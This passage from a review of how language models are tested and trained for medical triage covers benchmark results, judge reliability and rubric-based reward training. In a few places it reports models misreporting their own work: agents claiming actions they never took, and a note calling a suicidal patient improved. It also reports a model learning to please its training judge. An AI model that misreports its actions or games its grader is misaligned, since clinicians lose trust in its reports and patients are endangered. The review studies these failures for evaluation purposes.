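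Tests and real services also differ in their share of emergencies. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a test by the Canadian clinical software maker Cortico, gives models short summaries of synthetic patients. In Cortico's early run of 20 models, the safest one escalated 28% of benign cases and missed 2% of those that needed prompt attention. According to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, 640 of the 900 patients in the current set are serious cases. A model with the same error rates would be correct in about 90% of its escalations on that set. If only 20 in every 1,000 patients were serious cases, about 7% of its escalations would be correct. Techcouver (2026) notes that clinicians may eventually ignore excessive warnings, so a model that looks cautious in testing could become useless in a clinic.

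Finally, the reference label in hospital records is usually the original triage decision. Sax and colleagues estimated that about a third of adult visits received the wrong ESI level. If so, a model that was always right would match the records only about two-thirds of the time, while one that reproduced every human mistake would score 100%. Later outcomes, such as admission to intensive care, are only a partial check because they also depend on the patient's treatment and how the hospital uses its beds.

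### Seven models on a Greek hospital's records

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Twenty-five physicians had assigned ESI levels as the patients arrived. The researchers turned each record into a short English text with the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if the physician had recorded them. From this text, the models had to give an ESI level, choose one of 15 destinations in the hospital and predict whether the patient would be admitted.

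The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which weights a two-level disagreement four times as heavily as a one-level disagreement.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as the physician | Average over-triage, in ESI levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
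| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

The paper's abstract gives different figures, with a kappa of about 0.467 and a raw accuracy of 61.7% for both DeepSeek and Claude. The abstract is probably wrong about Claude, because Claude's kappa was also 0.074 below DeepSeek's in a separate comparison on matched patients. The 61.7% does not match any model's exact agreement in the detailed results.

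A single measure can mislead. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average bias of the seven models and matched the physicians' triage level more often than Grok or Qwen did, yet it had the lowest kappa. An average bias near zero can mean that over-triage and under-triage cancel out.

GPT-5 Instant's admission predictions were close to chance. It predicted admission for fewer than 25% of the patients whom physicians admitted and for about 15% of those they did not admit. Claude had the best balance, identifying about 75% of admissions and 76% of discharges. Qwen identified slightly more of the admissions (79%) but only 57% of the discharges.

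These averages don't show how often a model under-triaged the sickest patients. The closest evidence is how well the models chose where to send patients. Claude did well on eye and ear problems but poorly on the shock room, which takes critically ill patients. Its F1 score for the shock room was 0.185, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of shock-room patients a model finds with the share of its shock-room referrals that are correct. Claude chose internal medicine for many patients who belonged in the shock room or the fast-track area for minor problems.

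The models were at an unfair disadvantage because only the physicians could see the patients. But missing vital signs may have helped the models. They were missing mainly for patients with clearly mild problems, so their absence was a clue to the physician's own judgement.

Nedos and colleagues also excluded answers that did not follow the required format, which removed 9.6% of DeepSeek's cases. An unusable answer is still a failure in a working emergency department. Counting those cases as disagreements would lower DeepSeek's exact agreement from 59.4% to about 54%, still the highest of the seven models. Newer versions have replaced all seven, so their ranking matters less than the disagreement between the measures.

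### Which of two children is sicker

Emergency departments often have to compare patients to decide who should be seen next. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, tested a model on such comparisons using 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals in California. They paired visits that had different ESI levels and asked GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered the version of ChatGPT Health tested in January, which child needed care more urgently. Its answers agreed with the clinicians' levels in 73% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

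Its accuracy depended on how far apart the two children's ESI levels were. It was 96% when one child was at level 1 and the other at level 5, but only 61% for levels 1 and 2. Half of all pairs had one child at level 3 and the other at level 4, and accuracy on these was 65%. For pairs that differed by more than one level, overall accuracy was 87%.

Accuracy on pairs measures much the same thing as AUROC, and four leading models had AUROCs of 0.88–0.99 on the written cases used by Yamin and colleagues. The patients and the task were different, so the gap does not measure how much performance drops on real records. It does suggest that high scores on clear written cases are a poor guide to performance on the many patients in the middle of the scale.

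Age had a large effect on accuracy. When the model compared an infant with a teenager, it was right 89% of the time if the infant was sicker, but only 52% of the time if the teenager was. Clinicians are also known to over-triage younger children and under-triage older ones, so the reference labels probably share this bias, and the model was biased towards younger children even relative to those labels. A hospital that used it to reorder the waiting room could leave sick teenagers waiting longer.

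Narang and colleagues also compared the model and the clinicians against patient outcomes. In pairs where only one child was admitted to hospital, the clinicians' ESI levels identified that child 91% of the time and the model did so 85% of the time. The model did at least as well as ESI at identifying the child who needed longer intensive care and the child who died within 30 days, although only 217 pairs included a death.

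The admission result favours the clinicians because every pair had different ESI levels, so their scores could never tie. With the mix of levels in this study, about 31% of randomly chosen pairs would tie, and ESI alone could not determine which child should go first. The model also had an advantage, because it read notes that physicians wrote later in the visit. These were cut down to the sections closest to what a triage nurse would know, but they could still contain details that emerged after triage.

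### How well people do on similar measures

Nobody triaged the Thessaloniki patients a second time, so DeepSeek's kappa of 0.467 can't be compared with a kappa between humans on the same patients. In Lee and colleagues' Korean study, emergency physicians reviewed 50 cases without seeing the nurses' decisions and agreed with the nurses on 46 (92%), a kappa of 0.793. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval for kappa is wide, from 0.60 to 0.99. In all four disagreements, the physicians thought the nurse had under-triaged the patient. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which Korean nurses made errors in 14.7% of triage decisions, less than half the rate that Sax and colleagues estimated in the US.

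The best model in the Korean study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the nurses in 73.8% of cases when separating urgent patients from less urgent ones. That is barely better than calling everyone urgent, which would have scored 72.0% because 761 of the 1,057 patients were urgent. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 72.0%, and it came close to calling everyone urgent, since it gave that label to 77% of the less urgent patients.

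Accuracy also did not reflect a large change in how cautious Gemini 2.5 Flash was when Lee and colleagues reran it with three worked examples and an instruction to avoid under-triage when in doubt.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Basic prompt | Prompt with examples and caution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| Urgent patients missed, of 761 | 244 | 82 |
| Less urgent patients called urgent, of 296 | 33 | 198 |

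With the second prompt, the model identified 162 more urgent patients but raised 165 more false alarms, so its accuracy was slightly lower. Anyone who considers a missed urgent patient even twice as bad as a false alarm should still prefer the second prompt.

The study excluded patients at the two most urgent levels because asking them for consent to be recorded could have delayed their treatment. It therefore cannot show whether a model would recognise someone in immediate danger, and most other studies that need patients' consent to record them will probably have the same gap.

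### When patients use the tool

Records and transcripts show how a model judges a patient, but not whether the patient understands its advice or follows it. The clearest warning comes from the study by Bean and colleagues, in which people using a language model did no better than the control group. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the result cannot be explained by less capable people choosing to use a chatbot. However, a frightened patient might read the advice either more or less carefully than someone acting out an illness.

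In the Boston study, AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models and questioned real patients by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. It then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distressed, if the chat might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

The 98 patients in the final analysis completed both the chat and the appointment, and no chat had to be stopped. According to Brodeur and colleagues, the supervising physicians spoke up three times, once to check symptoms and rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two concerned triage or safety-netting, which an unsupervised chatbot would have to handle alone. Live Well News' *Google's AI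 chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six corrections or additions.

Zero stops in about 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. That range applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, and each had to use a computer rather than a phone and speak English as a main language. The study shows that AMIE can take a history under supervision, but because staff had screened the patients, it provides little evidence about whether AMIE would recognise an emergency.

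The study found a weakness in the handover. Clinicians received the transcript and a summary before each visit, but in 16 of the 60 visits for which they completed a survey, they had not had a chance to read either. Even a red flag at the top of the summary won't escalate a case if nobody reads it in time.

The older, rule-based tools reviewed by Alamoudi and colleagues have been tested more with real patients. Across the four studies, under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. When the researchers combined the results, they got an under-triage rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 92%. That interval is too wide for the combined rate to be a useful benchmark for a new product.

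Different definitions explain part of the range. The 2% comes from a Canadian study that counted under-triage only when it could have caused harm. The 17.2% comes from a Finnish study of a symptom checker, which gave 151 of 877 patients less urgent advice than a nurse did. That study still rated 97.6% of the tool's decisions as safe, because it treated 130 of those 151 as acceptable.

A lenient definition can also hide a dangerous language model. On the Nigerian cases in *IyawoBench v2.0*, Llama 3.1 8B never sent an emergency patient home, so it would have scored perfectly on a safety test that checked only for that. But it told 77 of 100 emergency patients to seek care that day instead of immediately, a delay that could kill someone with meningitis.

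### When an agent has to choose an action

An agent in a clinic has the added difficulty that new information can arrive while it is working. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such changes. In its 40 scenarios, an agent updates notes, looks up evidence, answers patients' messages or routes calls to a nurse line. Each scenario has two versions with different surface details, and each version has five variants, making 400 episodes.

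One of the five variants gives complete and unambiguous information. The other four respectively remove an essential fact, add an outdated summary, add a contradiction, and introduce a red flag after the request. The agent must choose between answering, asking for clarification, declining and escalating to a human. For a routine repeat prescription, the agent should answer, but it should ask for clarification if the dose is missing and escalate if a late message reports symptoms of thyroid hormone excess.

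Zheng and colleagues used 80 episodes for tuning and 320 for the results. Of those 320, 100 required escalation. An agent gained one point for each correct decision on whether to escalate, lost one for a needless escalation and lost five for a missed one. The final score was the average per episode. Escalating every episode would score −0.375, never escalating would score −0.875, and a perfect agent would score 1.

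The researchers describe this as a 5:1 cost ratio, but the points for correct decisions reduce the effective ratio to 3:1. Missing an emergency scores six points less than catching it, and escalating needlessly scores two points less than holding back. The best policy is therefore to escalate when the probability of an emergency exceeds 25%, whereas the penalties alone would put that threshold at 16.7%. Anyone who copies the scoring should check that it produces the ratio they intended.

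The five models were small and open, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They were told to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information, and that missed escalations were worse than needless ones.

| Model | Right action, complete information | Right action, contradiction added | Required escalations missed | Missed after keyword check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
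| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 0% | 97% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 12% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 78% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 41% | 90% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 84% | 48% | 12% |

Qwen3-1.7B handled nine in ten episodes correctly when the information was complete and none when it was contradictory. A test without contradictions would not have revealed this failure. Outdated summaries caused far fewer errors, and all three Qwen models chose correctly in at least 91% of those episodes. Gemma was often too cautious when the information was complete, but caution was usually right when a fact was missing, and Gemma scored 97% on those episodes.

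In many of the failures, the model identified the danger but chose too weak an action. In one episode, a request for potassium supplements relied on a low morning result, while a newer result was dangerously high but possibly unreliable. Gemma identified the danger but declined to act, with a stated confidence of 95%, instead of alerting anyone. In another, it named the symptoms of thyroid hormone excess but only asked a clarifying question. Qwen3-1.7B made a worse error. After a visit, a patient disclosed active suicidal thoughts, and the model wrote a note saying that the patient had improved.

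The models' stated confidence averaged 83–95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions, so it was little help in finding these errors. The instructions about uncertainty reduced missed escalations for Qwen3.5-9B from 48% to 32% but raised them for Gemma from 36% to 48%, because Gemma began asking questions in cases it had previously escalated.

The last column of the table gives the results when a simple program checked the text for phrases that signal danger, contradiction or missing facts, and overrode the model when it found enough of them. Missed escalations fell sharply. Between 7% and 17% of the episodes that did not require escalation were now escalated, although the researchers' labels accepted escalation in some of these.

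That improvement would probably not carry over to a real clinic. The researchers knew the scenarios when they wrote the phrase lists, and when they reworded 30 of the phrases, the program missed all 30. It recognised "shortness of breath" but not the medical term, "dyspnea". It also raised a false alarm for a numb arm because "pharmacy, lot number" contains the letters "arm" and "numb".

One researcher wrote all the test's reference labels, and no clinicians checked them. The 320 episodes come from only 32 scenarios. A large commercial model might also do much better than any of the five tested.

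*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Amazon, tested stronger models as well. Ten models talked with simulated patients in 1,200 scenarios and used 15 software tools to book appointments, manage prescriptions and arrange video visits. Several language models then graded each conversation on 102 criteria. The share of conversations that passed on triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest, a wider spread than on any other quality measured.

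The typical triage failure was to carry out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. An agent can correctly book the appointment a patient asked for and never find out that the patient needs care today. The weakest models also reported actions they had not taken. The strongest models failed on clinical safety in only 1–3% of cases, for example by leaving out crisis resources in an emergency.

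These grades are less certain than the 79–93% agreement between clinicians and the grading models suggests, because that figure counts scores one point apart on a five-point scale as agreement. Two graders who picked scores at random would agree this closely 52% of the time. The patients were also language models, which may describe symptoms more clearly and follow advice more readily than the people in the study by Bean and colleagues.

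### How an evaluator can find these errors

| Setting | Error that a vignette would not reveal | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | The model repeats the triage staff's mistakes and scores well for doing so | Have other clinicians triage a sample without seeing the first decision, and check later outcomes |
| Conversation with a patient | The patient leaves out a red flag, or ends the chat with the wrong idea of what to do | Ask patients what they plan to do, then find out what they did and what was wrong with them |
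| Clinical software | The agent writes that it has escalated a case but has not, or ignores a message that arrives late | Compare its messages with the log of its actions, and add red flags partway through test cases |
| Handover to staff | The agent escalates correctly, but nobody reads the alert in time | Measure how long it takes a person to open each alert and act on it |

Missed emergencies are the hardest errors to find in a live service, because the patients are among the people the model told not to go to hospital. In the earlier example, a model catches 19 of the 20 emergencies among 1,000 users and needlessly sends about 118 other people to hospital. The hospital will soon notice the needless visits. But the one missed emergency is among the 863 people who never came, and a reviewer who checks 100 of their conversations at random has only a 12% chance of including it.

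Linking conversations to later hospital records would find more of these patients, but hospital attendance is an imperfect guide to who needed care. In the US study reviewed by Alamoudi and colleagues, 53% of the people whom a COVID-19 tool directed to emergency care had no emergency visit in the next 48 hours. Some may have ignored good advice, and others may have rightly judged themselves well enough to stay at home. Telling these groups apart requires a follow-up call or a clinician's review.

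Reviewers also need to record missed escalations and inappropriate ones separately. The form that physicians used in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of software used during real consultations, has a box for each. A single score for treatment quality would combine the two errors, so a developer could not tell whether the software should escalate more or less often.

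## Turning clinical criteria into a reward

To train a model to avoid these errors, a developer needs a reward that is higher for better triage. To build one, the developer collects questions, writes criteria for a good answer to each, weights the criteria, and combines a judge's verdicts on them into a single number.

### HealthBench as source and yardstick

Many developers take their criteria from HealthBench, test their models on it, or both. It contains 5,000 conversations, 1,000 of which form a harder subset called HealthBench-Hard. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani et al., 2026) reports that 262 physicians contributed to it over 11 months. Each conversation has its own criteria, which OpenAI groups into seven themes, including emergency referrals, asking for missing context, and responding under uncertainty.

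HealthBench also has 34 criteria on which physicians reached a consensus. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), these test whether an answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. The paper measures both rubric coverage, the share of points an answer earns on the criteria written for its conversation, and appropriateness, the answer's score on the consensus criteria. The researchers kept the consensus criteria out of training to use them as a separate check.

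Using one collection for both training and testing can inflate a score. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested on HealthBench-Hard and had a model write training criteria using examples from only the other 4,000 conversations, which kept the test questions out of training. But the training criteria still imitated the test criteria, so part of any improvement may come from the trained model learning what HealthBench's physicians tend to list.

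### Choosing the questions

Training questions come from different sources. Wang and colleagues started with 2,082 medical consultations. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 103,575 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) drew 70% of its questions from a collection that Lyu and colleagues describe as mostly exam-style. Exam questions usually supply the facts needed to answer them, so a model has little need to ask a patient about red flags.

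A triage set also needs mild cases that resemble the emergencies, or a model could earn full marks by sending everyone to hospital.

Developers often remove easy material to save computing time. Wang and colleagues dropped the criteria that the starting model already met in at least 75% of its answers, which cut the number of criteria from 25,020 to 14,411. The trained model's overall score barely changed, from 20.2 to 19.9, but its score on emergency referrals fell from 26.2 to 20.0. Two stricter cut-offs also lowered the emergency referral score. Each setting has only one score, so chance may explain some of the drop, but the result makes sense. If a model refers the asthma patient in four answers out of five, this rule drops the criterion as easy, although the model still fails to refer him in one answer out of five.

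### Writing the criteria

The main ways of writing criteria differ in how much physician time they need.

| Method | Example | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians write criteria for each question | HealthBench | 262 physicians over 11 months |
| A model drafts them and physicians revise | Lyu and colleagues | 111 physicians, 632 hours, $15,173 for 7,034 questions |
| Experts approve a short list that applies to many questions | Yang and colleagues | Two experts over several weeks, for 29 criteria |
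| Several models write them and keep what they agree on | Zhu and colleagues | None per question; two experts checked a sample |

Lyu and colleagues had three physicians choose the better of two answers to each question. All three agreed on only 55.2% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.47. The majority choice became the reference, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of criteria to fit it. One physician then reviewed the draft and another audited the changes, and they repeated this until they agreed. They accepted about three-quarters of the rubrics in the first round.

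The procedure costs only about $2.16 per question and takes about 5.4 minutes of physician time. If the reported hours cover all the steps, physicians made at least five checks in those 5.4 minutes, which leaves about a minute per check to notice problems such as a draft that omits a red flag. That is not much time. Two physicians also outvoted a third on almost half of the questions, and the final criteria do not record these disagreements, although a two-to-one split suggests that the right answer is debatable.

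Criteria that can be reused across many questions reduce the expert work needed for each one. Yang and colleagues grouped HealthBench criteria with similar meanings and condensed each group into a general one, such as not inventing clinical information. The saving in expert work is smaller than it appears in the table, because the two experts were condensing criteria that HealthBench's physicians had already written. Lyu and colleagues similarly condensed their criteria into 119 principles, some of which depend on whether a case is an emergency, might be one, or is not.

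General criteria are a weak fit for triage because someone still has to decide when each one applies. Under one of the 29, an answer should indicate the high risk of a condition and imply urgent action, which is right for the man with asthma but not for someone with a mild sore throat. Yang and colleagues had a language model pick the relevant criteria for each question, and its choices matched the human ones 83% of the time. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label the urgency of 16,872 new questions before it wrote criteria for them. In both cases a model does the triage before training begins, and if it mistakes an emergency for a routine problem, the reward will favour the wrong disposition.

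To reduce the influence of any single model, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write 20 to 30 criteria per question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro removed faulty criteria and grouped those with the same meaning. Only criteria that all three models had proposed were kept. Each question had at most ten of these, plus two general criteria on factual correctness and whether the response was appropriate.

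In a blinded comparison, two medical experts reviewed samples from this process alongside criteria written by a single model. Both rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, against about 86% of the others. The sample covered only 17 questions, and the two sets did not clearly differ in the share of criteria that passed all four of the experts' quality checks. Requiring unanimity also discards useful criteria that only one model generated, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, and in triage one of these could be the criterion that covers a rare red flag.

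Such reviews can find bad criteria but are poor at finding missing ones. In Wang and colleagues' study, a physician rated 90.7% of the model-written criteria for 60 cases as clinically meaningful. That figure would be the same if every list had left out the referral. A better check would be to have clinicians name the most important decision in each case before they see the criteria, and then look for it in the list.

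### Weighting and adding up the criteria

The usual reward adds the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divides by the total of all the positive weights:

R = (sum of wᵢ × sᵢ) / (sum of the positive wᵢ), limited to the range 0 to 1.

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. A criterion that describes a mistake has a negative weight, so meeting it lowers the reward.

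Suppose the rubric for the asthma patient gives 10 points for sending him to the emergency department and 5 points each for six other criteria, such as explaining how to use his inhaler. The maximum score is 40 points. The rubric also subtracts 10 points for advising him to wait until morning.

| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all seven positive criteria | 40 | 1.00 |
| Meets everything except the referral | 30 | 0.75 |
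| As above, and also advises him to wait | 20 | 0.50 |
| Gives the referral and nothing else | 10 | 0.25 |
| Only advises him to wait | −10 | 0 |

An answer that tells him to wait until morning but is thorough about everything else can score twice as much as one that tells him to go to hospital. The referral would have to be worth more than 30 points to outweigh the other six criteria combined. The reward also can't fall below 0, so a reply that contains only the dangerous advice gets the same reward as an empty one.

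Wang and colleagues allow weights from −10 to 10, reserve 8 to 10 for critical and potentially life-saving actions, and let a question have up to 25 criteria. On a long list, even the maximum weight can be a small part of the total. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead sorts criteria into essential, important, extension and pitfall, and describes its criteria for medical correctness as a "circuit breaker" for the whole evaluation. A rule like this could prevent points for minor criteria from making up for a dangerous error, as they can when scores are simply added.

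Yang et al. and Zhu et al. both weighted all criteria equally in training. In the asthma example, a response that met only the referral criterion would score 1/7, or 0.14, and one that met every criterion except the referral would score 0.86. With equal weights, the developer doesn't have to justify each number, but the most important decision counts no more than a minor explanation.

Zhu and colleagues changed how the judge scores each criterion. The judge gives 1 if the answer covers the point correctly, 0 if it omits the point and −1 if it gets the point wrong. With yes-or-no scoring, an answer that doesn't say where to go and one that tells the man to stay at home would both score 0.86 if they met the other six criteria. Three-way scoring would lower the second to 0.71. They also subtract points for length, but only above 6,144 tokens, or roughly 4,500 words.

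### Turning rewards into changes in the model

The most common training method in this work is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares the model's answers to the same question, often eight of them, by calculating how far each reward is above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of four answers to the asthma patient, the result might be as follows.

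| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the referral and nothing else | 0.25 | −1.16 |
| Gives the referral and meets two other criteria | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| Meets everything except the referral | 0.75 | +0.39 |
| Meets all seven criteria | 1.00 | +1.16 |

Training makes the third answer more likely and the first two less likely, even though the third is the only one of the three that never tells the man to go to hospital.

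Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the model gets no direct information about which sentence earned the points. It has to learn this from many groups of answers, where good sentences appear more often in the better ones. Zhu and colleagues keep the changes gradual by no longer reinforcing a token once it is 28% more likely than when the model wrote the answer, and no longer discouraging one once it is 20% less likely. Some developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

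A criterion affects the advantages only if some answers in the group meet it and others do not. If all eight answers omit the referral, each loses the same amount, so raising the criterion's weight from 10 to 100 would not change the advantages. Suppose the starting model refers the asthma patient in 5% of its answers. The chance that all eight answers omit the referral is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the model would learn nothing about referral from about two-thirds of the groups.

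Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the link between the points and the relative seriousness of the two errors. Suppose a missed emergency is judged ten times as bad as a needless referral, so a referral earns 10 points in an emergency and loses 1 point in a mild case. If half of the eight answers refer the patient in each case and nothing else differs, the better answers get an advantage of 0.94 in both cases, and the factor of ten disappears. For patients whose messages look alike, training would then favour referral only when more than half of them have an emergency, whereas a ratio of 10 calls for a threshold of 9%. Leaving out the division would preserve the ratio in this simple case. A developer who wants a particular threshold should still measure it after training instead of assuming that the points have set it.

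### When all the answers tie

If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens more often as the model improves. In the main run by Zhu and colleagues, ties rose from 2.8% of groups in the first pass through the questions to 7.7% in the third, and most of the tied groups had a perfect score. Wang and colleagues skip groups whose rewards are nearly equal.

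To learn from the eight tied answers, Zhu and colleagues divide them into four pairs and ask a judge which answer in each pair is better. The judge then sees each pair again in the opposite order, because language models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first. If it picks the same answer both times, that answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

The judge gave a consistent preference for only 120 of 3,388 pairs. It rated 2,923 equal, and its verdict on another 314 changed when the order changed. The 120 pairs came from 0.6% of all the groups in training. The run with these comparisons scored 30 points higher on a test of following instructions than the run without them, but only 0.25 points higher on the average of six medical tests. Much of the difference may be chance because there was only one training run of each kind, although such a small share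 of the groups could in principle have a large effect.

An example that Zhu and colleagues give in favour of the method also shows a fault in the judge. Two answers to a question about radiation dose each received a perfect reward. One gave the correct 2.14 units per hour, while the other needlessly multiplied by 3,600 and gave about 7,690. A criterion required the value 2.14, so the second answer should have failed it. The answers tied only because of the judge's mistake, which the comparison happened to correct.

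### The judge as a measuring instrument

According to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), HealthBench's own grading method sends the judge a separate request for each criterion and gets back a yes or no. The standard settings allow some randomness, so the same answer may pass a criterion once and fail it the next time. *HealthBench-Psych* turned the randomness off, which makes verdicts repeatable but no more accurate.

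Training needs many verdicts. The main run by Zhu and colleagues required about 1.4 million, with eight answers to each question and about 11.5 criteria per answer. Developers therefore tend to use smaller, cheaper judges in training than in the final test, where they usually use GPT-4.1.

Yang and colleagues report that OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's performance on this task against 60,896 physician labels, and that in five of the seven themes it agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did. For triage, the emergency-referral theme matters more than the total.

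Wang and colleagues measured how well five open models agreed with GPT-4.1 on about 2,400 criteria from 200 cases. They then trained the same small model with four different judges and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results on HealthBench-Hard.

| Judge | Kappa with GPT-4.1 | Score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 14.6 |
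| Qwen3-30B | 0.42 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.24 | 13.6 |

The starting model scored 7.2, so training with even the weakest judge produced a large improvement on this measure. A judge's agreement with GPT-4.1 did not reliably predict the trained model's score, as Qwen3-30B agreed less than Qwen3-8B but trained a better-scoring model. Wang and colleagues also report near-perfect agreement across their whole panel of judges, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.999. This figure is hard to believe, because alpha corrects for chance much as kappa does, and the average kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.44.

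Other comparisons show smaller gaps between judges. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) tested judges against HealthBench's physician labels. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.71, Qwen3-235B 0.68 and Qwen3-32B about 0.67. Yet when Qwen3-32B graded its own answers on HealthBench-Hard, its average score was 0.29, while GPT-4.1 gave the same model 0.15. Raising every answer's score equally would do no harm in GRPO, because the method subtracts the group's average, but raising scores only for some kinds of answer, such as long ones, would change what the model learns.

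The choice of judge also affects the final score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) graded the same saved answers twice, first with GPT-4o-mini and then with a model from another company. With the second judge, the score of a model trained with GPT-4o as its judge fell from 33.5 to 28.5, while the score of one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 fell only from 33.8 to 33.2. The first model had apparently learned, in part, to write answers that GPT-family judges score highly, so the final test should use a judge unrelated to the training judge.

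### What judge errors do to the referral criterion

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can tolerate substantial judge error. Even its three strongest judges were unanimous on only 81.5% of 454 HealthBench criteria, so pairs of them agreed about 88% of the time on average. Models trained with some weaker judges still reached similar scores, but a model trained with Qwen3-8B as its judge scored lower than it had before training.

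Random errors are easier to tolerate. Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time whether or not an answer contains the referral. Answers with the referral then pass 88% of the time, and answers without it pass 12%. The difference is 76 percentage points instead of the 100 a perfect judge would produce, so the training signal is about a quarter weaker but still rewards including the referral.

The judge's errors matter more when referrals are rare. If only 5% of the model's answers contain the referral, this judge will correctly pass 4.4% of all answers and wrongly pass another 11.4%. Almost three-quarters of the rewards for referral would then go to answers that contain none. With enough groups, the model might still learn to refer, but slowly, and as calculated above, two-thirds of its groups would contain no referral.

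A judge's systematic errors do not average out. For example, a judge might pass any answer that mentions the emergency department, including one that tells the asthma patient to go there only if he feels worse tomorrow. That answer would earn the same 10 points as one that sends him there now, so more training would teach the model to mention the emergency department but not when to send the patient there.

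An overall agreement rate can hide a judge's errors on referral criteria. If one question in 20 has a referral criterion and each question has 12 criteria, only one verdict in 240 concerns referral. A judge that got every one of those wrong would lose 0.4 percentage points of overall agreement.

Developers should therefore have clinicians check the judge's verdicts on referral criteria separately, counting the answers it wrongly passes and those it wrongly fails. The sample should include answers from late in training. Wang and colleagues compared their judges on answers from a standard model, and a judge that grades those correctly may still miss a referral buried in the much longer answers that reward training can produce.

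## What reward training has improved

Reward training has improved medical answers on average, and in one study physicians clearly preferred the trained model. The evidence that it improves escalation is weaker, and hardly anyone has measured whether it makes a model's dispositions more consistent.

### Single answers

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in four runs. Three runs used the same 7,034 medical questions but different criteria: GPT-5.1's drafts, physicians' revisions of those drafts, and new criteria based on the 119 general principles. The fourth used principle-based criteria and added 16,872 questions. The team tested each model on HealthBench and on LLMEval-Med, a medical test with sections on reasoning and on safety and ethics.

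| Criteria used in training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench, all | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physician-revised | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Principle-based | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Principle-based, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

The physicians' revisions added little on HealthBench-Hard. Training on the draft criteria, which already reflected the answers most physicians had preferred, raised the score by 16.0 points, and training on the revised criteria raised it by 17.7. The extra 1.7 points could easily be noise, because Wang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same starting model on the same questions and got 7.0 instead of 5.2, a difference of 1.8. Revision helped more on the full HealthBench (4.1 points) and on medical reasoning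 (6.9 points).

Many of the revised criteria may never have influenced the model. Training usually stopped within 20 steps because scores had levelled off. If each step used 64 questions, 20 steps covered at most 1,280 of the 7,034 questions.

Lyu and colleagues first tried imitation. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions with access to the scoring criteria, and Qwen3-4B was trained to copy them. Qwen3-4B's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no lasting gain. Reward training did improve scores on questions the model had not seen, but the two methods used different training questions, so this is not a strict comparison.

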